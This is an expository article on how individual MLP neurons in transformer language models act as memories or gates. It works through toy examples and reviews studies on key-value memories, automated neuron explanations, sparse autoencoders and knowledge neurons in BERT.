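# Single MLP neurons as gates and memories in transformer language models

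## How one neuron reads, writes and changes a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. The units in a transformer that most resemble the neurons of older neural networks are in its feed-forward blocks, also called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied a replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium, which has 98,304 of these neurons and is very small by present standards.

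Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, describe an MLP neuron in two main ways. They describe it either as a memory, which stores a pattern together with something that tends to follow it, or as a gate, which controls whether another signal has an effect. Both descriptions come from the same short formula, so they are easy to confuse, and telling which one fits a given neuron usually takes experiments as well as algebra.

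### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts out as the embedding, a vector the model has learned for the token at that position. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block, and each block computes an output from the stream and adds that output back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier blocks have added. "Reading" from the stream means taking dot products with it, and "writing" to it means adding a vector.

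Attention heads work in parallel inside the attention block and move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights that sum to one over that token and the ones before it, then copies a weighted mix of what it reads there to the current position. An MLP block processes each position separately, with no access to the others. If an MLP neuron responds to something three sentences back, some attention head must have carried that information forward first.

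After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (normalisation) and takes its dot product with each vocabulary token's unembedding vector. Each dot product is that token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

### One neuron as one term in a sum

Write x for the stream as an MLP block receives it, after a normalisation step of its own. Neuron i has input weights kᵢ, output weights vᵢ and a bias cᵢ, which is a fixed number. Its activation is

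aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x + cᵢ)

and the block's whole output is

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

where b is a constant vector and n is typically four times the number of coordinates in the stream. Textbooks usually write the same thing as two matrix multiplications with σ in between. The sum has the advantage that each neuron gets a term to itself: one number, computed from the stream, times one vector that never changes.

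The function σ makes the block nonlinear. The simplest choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother version, GeLU, which multiplies its input z by the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The result is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. For moderately negative z, it falls as low as about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron that looks "off" may still write a small negative multiple of its output vector.

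The memory view treats a neuron's input weights kᵢ as a stored pattern and its output weights vᵢ as the content retrieved when the stream x matches that pattern, which makes the dot product kᵢ · x large. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call the two vectors a key and a value. They also note that feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, so the blocks could store a lot if they are memories. The formula alone doesn't show that a neuron is a memory, because neurons in a network with random weights have the same form. The claim needs evidence that the key matches a recognisable pattern and that the value suits that pattern.

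The activation function σ lets a neuron act as a gate. A ReLU neuron contributes nothing when it is below its threshold, and most neurons are below it most of the time. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The input therefore determines which neurons' output vectors enter the sum and how much weight each one gets.

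The function σ also makes it sensible to study single neurons. It acts on each neuron's number separately, which makes the neurons special directions in the hidden layer (a "privileged basis"). The residual stream has no such directions. One could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect its 17th coordinate to mean anything.

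### Direct and indirect effects

Since the final stream is a sum, each token's logit splits into pieces, one for everything that ever wrote to the stream. Let x now stand for the final stream and uₜ for the unembedding vector of token t. The last normalisation step subtracts the mean of x's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is linear and can go into the neighbouring weights. The division is more awkward, because the divisor, s, depends on all of x. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the usual way round this, which is to treat s as a constant for the input at hand. Then

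logit of t = (x · uₜ) / s

and because x contains the term aᵢvᵢ, the logit contains the term

direct effect of neuron i on t = aᵢ (vᵢ · uₜ) / s

Apart from the scale s, a neuron's direct contribution to a token's logit is its activation times the dot product of its output weights with the token's unembedding vector. Because that dot product depends only on the weights, one can list the tokens whose logits a neuron raises or lowers without running the model on any text, as Gurnee and colleagues do. The list is misleading for a neuron that works mainly by changing s.

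As a small example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, s is 1 and there are no biases. A ReLU neuron has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (3, 0), and the vocabulary has only two tokens, A with unembedding vector (1, 0) and B with (0, 1). If the stream is (2, 1), the neuron computes 2 − 1 = 1 and adds (3, 0) to the stream. This raises A's logit from 2 to 5 and leaves B's at 1, so A's probability goes from 73% to 98%. If the stream is (1, 2), the neuron computes 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so neither logit changes.

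Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Experiments therefore often track the difference between the logits of two candidate words. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a model the words "The parents" and subtract the logit of "is" from that of "are".

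The neuron can also affect the prediction through later components, because what it writes stays in the stream for later blocks to read. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that any component's output can therefore influence any component downstream. Suppose a later layer contains a second ReLU neuron with input weights (1, 0), a bias of −4 and output weights (0, 2). The first neuron has changed the state from (2, 1) to (5, 1), so the second computes 5 − 4 = 1 and writes (0, 2), which raises B's logit from 1 to 3. Without the first neuron, it would have computed 2 − 4 = −2 and written nothing. The first neuron thus has no direct effect on B's logit but an indirect effect of 2, which would not appear in a list of the tokens its output weights favour.

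The strength of such a connection is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights, which is 3 here. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call these products virtual weights, and they exist between any two layers, even if others lie between them. A connection may not matter on a given input, because the receiving neuron can be far below its threshold.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) uses "indirect effect" for the entire change in output that passes through a neuron, including the part we call direct here.

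### Three claims in the word "gate"

A neuron may be called a gate in three senses. It may switch its own output on and off, but every ReLU neuron does that, so we learn little about a particular one from the label. It may multiply two readings of the residual stream, as neurons in the MLP blocks of Meta's Llama models do by design. Or it may change what other components do. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons of this third kind, which can leave a later attention head with almost no output.

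A neuron routes information in the strict sense only if it determines which later components receive or act on that information. A neuron that adds 3 to A's logit whenever it fires is supplying information, even if its threshold is very sharp. A looser usage is common. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) describes the on-off pattern of neurons in GPT-2 Small as "binary routing", where the pattern tracks whether a token needs the MLP's nonlinear processing. An on-off pattern can track that need without causing it, so the phrase leaves open whether any particular neuron redirects information.

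A neuron can be both a memory and a gate. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron is a small memory for A through its own output weights. It also gates the second neuron, which fires on the state (2, 1) only if the first one does.

### Changing a neuron to see what happens

A neuron's weights show only what it could do, so researchers test what it does on real text by changing its activation while the model runs and comparing the outputs. There are three common ways to do this.

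Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, the neuron's average over a dataset, or its value on an unrelated input. If the behaviour suffers, the model was relying on that activation for those inputs. Zero is the simplest replacement, but if a neuron's activation is rarely zero in ordinary use, later layers receive a residual stream unlike those in training. Arora and colleagues use averages in their main experiments for that reason.

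The choice can matter a good deal even in the toy model, for example when both neurons act together on the state (2, 1). If the dataset contains (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally often, the first neuron's average activation is 0.5.

| First neuron's activation | A's logit | B's logit | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (untouched) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (mean ablation) | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
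| 2 (doubled) | 8 | 9 | −1 |

With zero ablation, the neuron appears to raise A relative to B, but with mean ablation it appears to lower A slightly. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Setting the activation to its mean of 0.5 silences the second neuron but leaves half of the push towards A in place.

A null result from ablation is also hard to interpret, because a neuron can contribute to a prediction even when removing it has no visible effect. Models often have several neurons with nearly the same function, and later layers sometimes compensate for a missing component (the hydra effect).

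Activation patching copies the neuron's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In the toy model, the state (1, 2) normally gives logits of 1 for A and 2 for B. Copying in the activation of 1 from the state (2, 1) changes them to 4 and 2. The prediction switches from B to A, so in that setting a single number was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. Patching works best with prompts that differ in only one respect, because the result reflects whatever differs between them. It also uses a value that the model itself produced, although that value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the new run.

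Doing this exactly for every neuron is slow because each test needs its own run. Attribution patching is a faster estimate that multiplies the planned change in activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in activation. Naganna and colleagues used it to pick 2,000 candidate neurons per layer in Llama models doing arithmetic, then re-ranked those by exact patching. The re-ranking is useful because the estimate can get even the direction of an effect wrong. In the toy model, the estimate is that switching the first neuron off would raise the gap between A and B from 2 to 5, but the gap actually falls to 1. The estimate misses this because the gradient at the original activation doesn't reflect the threshold at which the second neuron becomes inactive.

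Steering means multiplying a neuron's activation or fixing it at a chosen value to test whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. In the last row of the table, someone who knew only the neuron's output weights would expect doubling the activation to favour A, but B wins. Successful steering shows that the neuron can control the output, but not that the model ordinarily uses the neuron that way. Gurnee and colleagues give this caution about some of their own experiments with fixed activations.

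Path ablation separates a neuron's direct effect from its indirect effect by deleting the neuron's contribution from the input of one chosen component and leaving it in the stream for all the others. Changing the neuron's activation can't separate them, because the new activation reaches everything the old one reached. In the toy example, deleting the first neuron's contribution from only the second neuron's input lowers B's logit from 3 to 1 and leaves A's at 5, so the indirect effect on B's logit is 2.

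Researchers run the same tests on whole groups of neurons. A circuit is a subset of a model's units and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. The circuit is faithful if ablating everything outside it preserves the behaviour, and complete if ablating the circuit itself removes the behaviour.

### Why one neuron may do many unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which complicates this account. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has neurons or dimensions.

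Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, as a pentagon. The drawback is interference, since features whose directions are not at right angles partly activate one another. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference does little harm, and a function like ReLU can filter out some of the remaining noise. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so high-dimensional spaces have much more room for features.

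A single neuron can respond in the same way to two unrelated features. In the toy stream, four features can be placed at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The neuron with input weights (1, −1) computes 1 for both the feature at (1, 0) and the one at (0, −1), so it writes (3, 0) in both cases. If later neurons cancel that output in one case, the neuron can work as a memory for one feature and be noise for the other. An experiment on prompts with only the first feature would miss the neuron's response to the second.

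Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own. A polysemantic neuron can also still be a usable unit of analysis on a given task. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B formed a nearly faithful and complete circuit for subject-verb agreement. This circuit was roughly as small as those they could build from sparse autoencoder features, which researchers train to separate superposed features.

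## Neurons read as key-value memories in a Wikipedia language model

Geva and colleagues tested the memory view in a language model that Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They tested the keys (input weights) first and then the values (output weights). The model has 247 million parameters, with 65,536 neurons across 16 layers. It uses ReLU and has a vocabulary of about 268,000 whole words.

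### What makes a neuron fire

The researchers drew ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total. They split the training text into sentences and ran the model on every prefix of each sentence, so "I love dogs" gave "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activation. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each one as shallow, such as a repeated word or phrase, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

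The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the retrieved texts fitted at least one of their neuron's patterns. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. Neuron 449 in layer 1 responds to text ending in "substitutes", whatever the subject. Some neurons combined shallow and semantic patterns, such as neuron 2546 in layer 6, which responds to military texts ending in "base" or "bases". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards. Neuron 1935 in layer 16 responds to passages about television shows, even though the passages share no particular wording.

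A second experiment, on 1,600 neurons, supports this division. Geva and colleagues deleted the first, the last or a random word from each neuron's top 50 texts. Deleting the last word changed the activation most, but this had less effect in the upper layers, as expected if neurons there depend less on exact wording.

An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron is hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron stores one memory, although the patterns often overlap. For neuron 895 in layer 5, 21 of the 25 texts end in "press". They include instructions to press a button in a video game, reports of post-match press conferences and a mention of a wrestling move called the Gorilla press. Two of the other four end in "switched", for no obvious reason. One word therefore accounts for most of what the annotator saw, but it has several unrelated meanings, and different words should follow it in each.

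The 25 texts are also a tiny and unusual sample of the inputs that activate a neuron. If a typical input activates 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, the average neuron is active on a similar share of inputs, or at least ten million texts in this corpus. The labels describe the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and may not describe what it does on other inputs.

### What a neuron writes

Geva and colleagues interpreted each neuron's output weights by scoring every token with the dot product from the direct-effect formula, a procedure known as vocabulary projection. Since ReLU activations are never negative, a stronger activation scales the scores without changing their order, so each neuron has a fixed ranking of the vocabulary. They then compared the top token in that ranking with the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most.

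In layers 1 to 10, a neuron's top-ranked word almost never matched the real next word in the text. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, reaching 3.5%. This is thousands of times the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but more than 96% of neurons still had no match. The test is strict because it uses only one text and one word per neuron. The upper layers also did better than the lower ones on a softer measure, the real next word's position in the neuron's ranking.

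A few neurons look just like the memories the theory describes. Geva and colleagues selected the 100 neurons whose projections put the most probability on one token, 97 of which are in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the neuron's top 50 texts continued with the token it favoured. The best case they list is neuron 881 in layer 15, which favours "part". 92% of its top 50 texts continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". For neuron 3186 in layer 12, which favours "jail", two of the 50 texts (4%) do.

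It is less clear why vocabulary projection fails in the lower layers. Geva and colleagues suggest that these layers may represent tokens in different directions from the final layer, in which case projecting them through the unembedding vectors produces little of use. Much of the lower neurons' effect may also be indirect, which vocabulary projection can't detect.

### Many memories at once

A dictionary lookup returns one entry. Earlier neural networks with an explicit key-value memory came closer to this than a transformer's MLP block does, because they passed the match scores through a softmax, which made the weights sum to one and let a strong match reduce the weight of the others. The MLP block has no softmax, so in this model hundreds of active neurons contribute to each layer's output.

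To find out what adding the neurons' outputs together does, Geva and colleagues projected each whole block's output onto the vocabulary for 4,000 texts that the model had not trained on. In every layer, for at least about 68% of the texts, the block's top token was not the top token of any of its 4,096 neurons.

For example, suppose one neuron adds 3 to the logit of word A and 2 to that of word C, while another adds 3 to B and 2 to C. The totals are 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, so C ranks highest, even though someone who looked up only one neuron's "entry" would predict A or B.

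In the texts where at least one neuron did predict the same token as its block, the target was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and 43% of the texts had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may "cache" very common patterns. If so, a single neuron can explain some easy predictions, but most others depend on many neurons together.

Something similar happens when a block adds its output to the residual stream. The stream's top token usually stays the same. When it changes, the new top token is rarely the one the block ranked highest and is usually a third token. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the block might work as a veto, lowering the leading candidate's score so that another can take its place.

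### From next words to groups of words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, put that conjecture to the test, using the same Wikipedia model and GPT-2. They treat a neuron's contribution as something that multiplies probabilities. Leaving normalisation aside, when neuron i adds aᵢvᵢ to the stream, the probability of token t changes by the factor

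exp(aᵢ (vᵢ · uₜ))

before all the probabilities are scaled to sum to one again. Only aᵢ depends on the input, so a neuron with a positive activation can push its list of tokens harder or more gently, but it can't choose among them to suit the text.

Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of 160 neurons in the Wikipedia model and 120 in GPT-2, and noted any theme shared by at least four of the tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to a theme, and neurons averaged 1.5 themes each. The figures for GPT-2 were 37% and 1.1.

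People are good at finding themes in lists of words, so the researchers included random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. Annotators assigned 22.7% of the random vectors' tokens to a theme for the Wikipedia model and 16% for GPT-2. In the Wikipedia model, all of these false themes were groups of names, which makes the real themes of meaning and grammar more convincing. Still, 45% of the real vectors' tokens in one model and 63% in the other fit no theme. Geva and colleagues think these results understate the structure, because the annotators had to judge uncommon words and word fragments without context.

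The themes appeared in every layer, including those where the earlier study had found almost no matches with the next word. So a lower-layer neuron may well promote a recognisable group of words without predicting the next one. This is a weaker kind of memory than the original one, because the neuron matches a pattern and makes words about food, say, somewhat more likely, while the rest of the model determines which of them is chosen. The outputs of whole blocks were harder to interpret than single neurons. When themes made of stop words and punctuation were excluded, 19.7% of the top tokens in block outputs fitted a theme in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2.

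A leading token seems to lose its place mostly because neurons promote its rivals, rather than because they veto it. The researchers ran 2,000 texts through a larger, 24-layer GPT-2 and recorded how much the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer raised or lowered the leading token's logit. When a token rose to the top and stayed there, the most positive contribution averaged 8.5 and the most negative −4.9. When a token lost the top place, these averages were 4.0 and −3.6, and the mean over the ten neurons was only 0.1. In the last few layers, however, some neurons do lower the leading token's logit sharply.

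Geva and colleagues also tried steering GPT-2 with ten neurons whose top tokens included words like "safe" and "thank". They held the neurons' activations at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts known to draw out toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Toxicity changed in the direction expected from the neurons' output weights, though it took ten neurons held at an unusually high value to produce the change.

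### Whether written explanations hold up

Reading neurons by hand is slow (one projection took an annotator 8.5 minutes), so researchers turned to language models. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) drew 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

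They interpreted each explanation as meaning that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else. To test whether the neuron fires on everything described, they had GPT-3.5 write words and phrases that fitted the explanation, then put these into sentences. To test whether it fires on nothing else, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the explanation.

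Only 64% of the phrases that fit an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the strings that activated it fit the explanation. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for a sentence about Wednesday evening but not for one about Thursday. It also fired for a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Still, GPT-4's explanations captured something real about what activates these neurons, since their combined score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when they were paired with random neurons.

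The scores were high despite these errors because each was calculated from just ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires on "2000" but not on "2001", an explanation that mentions both years will still score perfectly unless one of the random texts happens to contain "2001", which is unlikely. The 25 top texts in the Wikipedia study have the same weakness, and nobody ran the equivalent test on those labels.

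Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons causally affect how the model uses the concepts in their explanations. If a neuron represents years, then copying its activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They tried this patching on tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places, using increasingly large groups of neurons. Groups chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random groups of the same size, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Groups chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did much better than either. But a strong effect took hundreds of neurons, and they found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the answer as intended.

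This result counts against the explanations, but it is weaker evidence against the neurons having definite functions. An explanation can be wrong about a neuron that has one. And a neuron that supplies a fiftieth of the evidence for "2001" will fail a test that requires it to change the answer by itself, even if its explanation is right. The result does count against inferring that the model stores a year in a neuron because the neuron responds to years. Claims that a neuron stores a particular fact depend on this kind of inference.

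### Neurons compared with learned features

If a neuron is the wrong unit, the obvious alternative is a feature from a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions (the features) from a long list. Its formula resembles an MLP block's, with input weights, an activation function and output weights. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) therefore ran the standard tests for autoencoder features on the original neurons too.

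In one of these tests, a language model summarises the texts that activate a feature and then uses the summary to predict where else the feature will fire. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. These are the results for a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Unit | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| MLP neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
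| MLP neurons, keeping only the ten largest activations | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons in a model with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The neurons score close to the autoencoder features, and closer still when only the ten most active at each token are counted. Ye and colleagues conclude that autoencoders offer very limited advantages. But the last row weakens this result, because Gemma's neurons score only 0.03 higher than those of an untrained model, while the autoencoder features score 0.10 higher. A model can apparently get much of its score on this test without any stored knowledge.

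The two kinds of unit differed more on some other tests. Autoencoders sometimes split one simple property, such as "starts with S", across several features, but this hardly ever happened with neurons. Autoencoder features were better than neurons at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession. Both did very badly when the researchers tried to use them to change one attribute of an entity, scoring about 0.01 or lower.

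One of the researchers also judged 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma by their ten most activating texts, without knowing which were neurons and which were features. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. Annotators had found a pattern for every neuron in the Wikipedia model, but the two studies used different models, texts and standards. The earlier study required a pattern to appear in only three of 25 texts. The 72% failure rate for neurons is rough because it comes from one annotator and 50 neurons, but it is still a reason not to assume that a neuron picked at random from a recent model will have a readable key.

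The two methods can score similarly and still find different things. Ye and colleagues compared the output weights of Gemma's neurons with the features of a transcoder, which is related to the autoencoder and learns to imitate a whole MLP block. For 41% of the neurons, even the closest transcoder feature pointed in a quite different direction (a cosine similarity below 0.3), and only 5.7% had a near match. Their experiments don't establish whether the transcoder broke mixed neurons into their parts or invented features that the model doesn't use.

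### Splitting one neuron into several directions

A more recent method looks for the parts inside the neuron's own weights. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, call it ROTATE. It starts from vocabulary projection and asks how unevenly a weight vector treats the vocabulary. The measure is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised scores, minus 3:

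kurtosis = mean of ((zₜ − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here zₜ is the score of token t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. The value is zero if the scores follow a normal distribution. If ten tokens in a thousand scored 1 and the rest scored 0, it would be about 95. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B.

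Most neurons score lower, and ROTATE is based on the idea that they may be mixtures of high-scoring directions. The method searches for a new vector that has high kurtosis but still points roughly the same way as the neuron's weights. It then masks the tokens responsible for the high score and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. The resulting directions are called vocabulary channels. The method doesn't require running the model on text. Repeating the search from different random starting points gave much the same channels.

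Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model described each input-side channel, then wrote sentences that fitted the description and sentences that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of the channels passed. Autoencoder features matched to the same neurons passed 33% to 49% of the time. In another test, a language model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the right channel's description from five. It succeeded 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

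They also removed single channels from the neurons' weights. Removing one from a neuron's input weights brought its activation close to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and left it nearly unchanged on others. Part of this follows from the set-up, because they assigned each text to the channel that its residual stream matched best. Removing a channel from the output weights cut the appearance of that channel's tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel from the same neuron raised it slightly. For the output test, they inserted the weight vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat what it is given, so the result concerns what the weights encode, not how much the neuron affects predictions on ordinary text.

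The researchers chose 50 as a budget, so it is not a count of memories. Weaker activations give better evidence that neurons hold several things. In Llama, Avrahamy and colleagues combined a neuron's channels into one description and had a language model judge it against a description built from the neuron's strongest activations. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the judge preferred the channel-based description in 63% to 69% of comparisons. Descriptions based on the strongest activations seem to miss much of what a neuron responds to more weakly.

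Splitting the weights doesn't turn one neuron into several independent memories, however, because all of its input channels feed the same activation. A neuron that responds to both button presses and press conferences writes the same mixture of words in both cases, at different strengths, so other neurons have to supply any words specific to one or the other.

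## Knowledge neurons in BERT and the dispute over what they store

A stronger version of the memory view is that a handful of neurons store a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to find these neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They studied BERT, an older Google transformer that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Their version had 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total.

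### Finding the neurons for one fact

A fact here consists of a subject (Ireland), a relation (capital) and an answer (Dublin). Dai and colleagues expressed each fact in several sentences with the answer left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The sentences came from the ParaRel dataset and covered 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 phrasings each. This gave 253,448 sentences for 27,738 facts.

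For each sentence, they scored every neuron at the position of the blank using integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed this method to measure how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's output. For a single neuron, the formula is

score of neuron i = āᵢ × ∫₀¹ P′(αāᵢ) dα

Here āᵢ is the neuron's activation in an ordinary run, P(a) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is fixed at a, and P′(a) is how fast that probability changes as a increases. To compute the score, one raises the activation from zero to āᵢ, averages P′ along the way, and multiplies the average by āᵢ. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

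The intermediate steps matter because the slope at a single point can mislead, as it did in the two-neuron example. At the first neuron's usual activation, the slope of the gap between A and B is −3, but that slope holds only for activations above 2/3, where the second neuron is active. Below 2/3 the slope is +3. The integral is therefore 3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is how much the gap falls when the first neuron is turned off.

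The two numbers agree because, as Sundararajan and colleagues prove, the scores add up to the change in output between the starting point and the end point. If only one neuron changes, its score is P(āᵢ) − P(0), which is the effect of zero ablation. Dai and colleagues probably only approximated this score, because they needed just 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine sentences, which is far too fast for 20 separate steps on each of 36,864 neurons. They presumably changed many neurons together and divided the effect among them.

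For each sentence, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. Some of these might reflect the sentence's grammar or vocabulary rather than the fact, so the researchers then kept only neurons that recurred in most of the fact's sentences. For each relation, they started with a cut-off of 70% of sentences and moved it in steps of five percentage points until the relation's facts had between two and five neurons on average.

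The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the upper layers. The cut-off was adjusted to give a number in this range, so the figure is not evidence that BERT uses about four neurons per fact. The overlap between facts is more informative. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations.

### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

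Dai and colleagues then changed each fact's neurons and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. As a control, they repeated the selection using each neuron's activation in place of its score, which picks neurons that fire strongly whether or not they affect the answer.

| Neurons changed | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Strongly active neurons | −1.47% | −1.27% |

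The scores clearly identify neurons that matter for the answer, while high activation alone does not. But the method selects neurons whose removal should lower the answer's probability, so the 29% fall is partly a result of how they were selected. The rise after doubling their activations is better evidence, because the scores only cover activations between zero and the usual value. Both effects are moderate. A 29% fall would lower an answer's probability from 50% to about 35%, which may still leave it as the most probable answer.

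To see what activates the neurons, the researchers collected texts from the web. In texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, they blanked out the answer, and the neurons' average activation was 0.485. In texts that mentioned only the subject, they blanked out a random word, and the average was 0.019. The two sets of texts differ both in whether they express the fact and in what kind of word is missing, so a neuron that fires whenever a city name is missing would show a similar difference.

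Their examples suggest that the neurons respond to something more specific than a missing city name, but perhaps not to the fact itself. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on a text that calls Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, but only 1.27 on one that calls it perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland. The missing word is "Dublin" in both texts, so these neurons seem to depend on the mention of a capital.

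### The same search finds grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the search on English grammar to test whether its results are specific to facts. In the sentence "Carl cures those horses", the plural noun requires "those" rather than "that". They blanked out the determiner in 1,000 sentences of this kind and tried 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those".

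The search found one neuron for plural and one for singular. It identified neuron 1094 in layer 9 (counting from zero) for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It identified neuron 2096 in layer 10 for most of the singular combinations and none of the plural ones. Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both", and raised the probability of most singular ones. By Niu and colleagues' measures, the scores for grammar were about as concentrated as those for facts, and the neurons were in the same upper layers.

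The search therefore finds neurons that influence an answer, whether the answer depends on a fact or on a rule of grammar. BERT could still store facts in neurons, because it could store grammatical patterns in the same way. Niu and colleagues also argue that the contents of these neurons are too shallow to be knowledge. Silencing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. The neuron's contents seem to reflect which words tend to occur together, and Niu and colleagues call such contents "token expression patterns".

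How serious this objection is depends on what counts as knowledge. A model that learned from text may well represent Ireland's capital as a tendency for "Dublin" to appear in certain contexts. A neuron that stores this tendency would still be a memory in the key-value sense, even if a philosopher wouldn't call the tendency knowledge.

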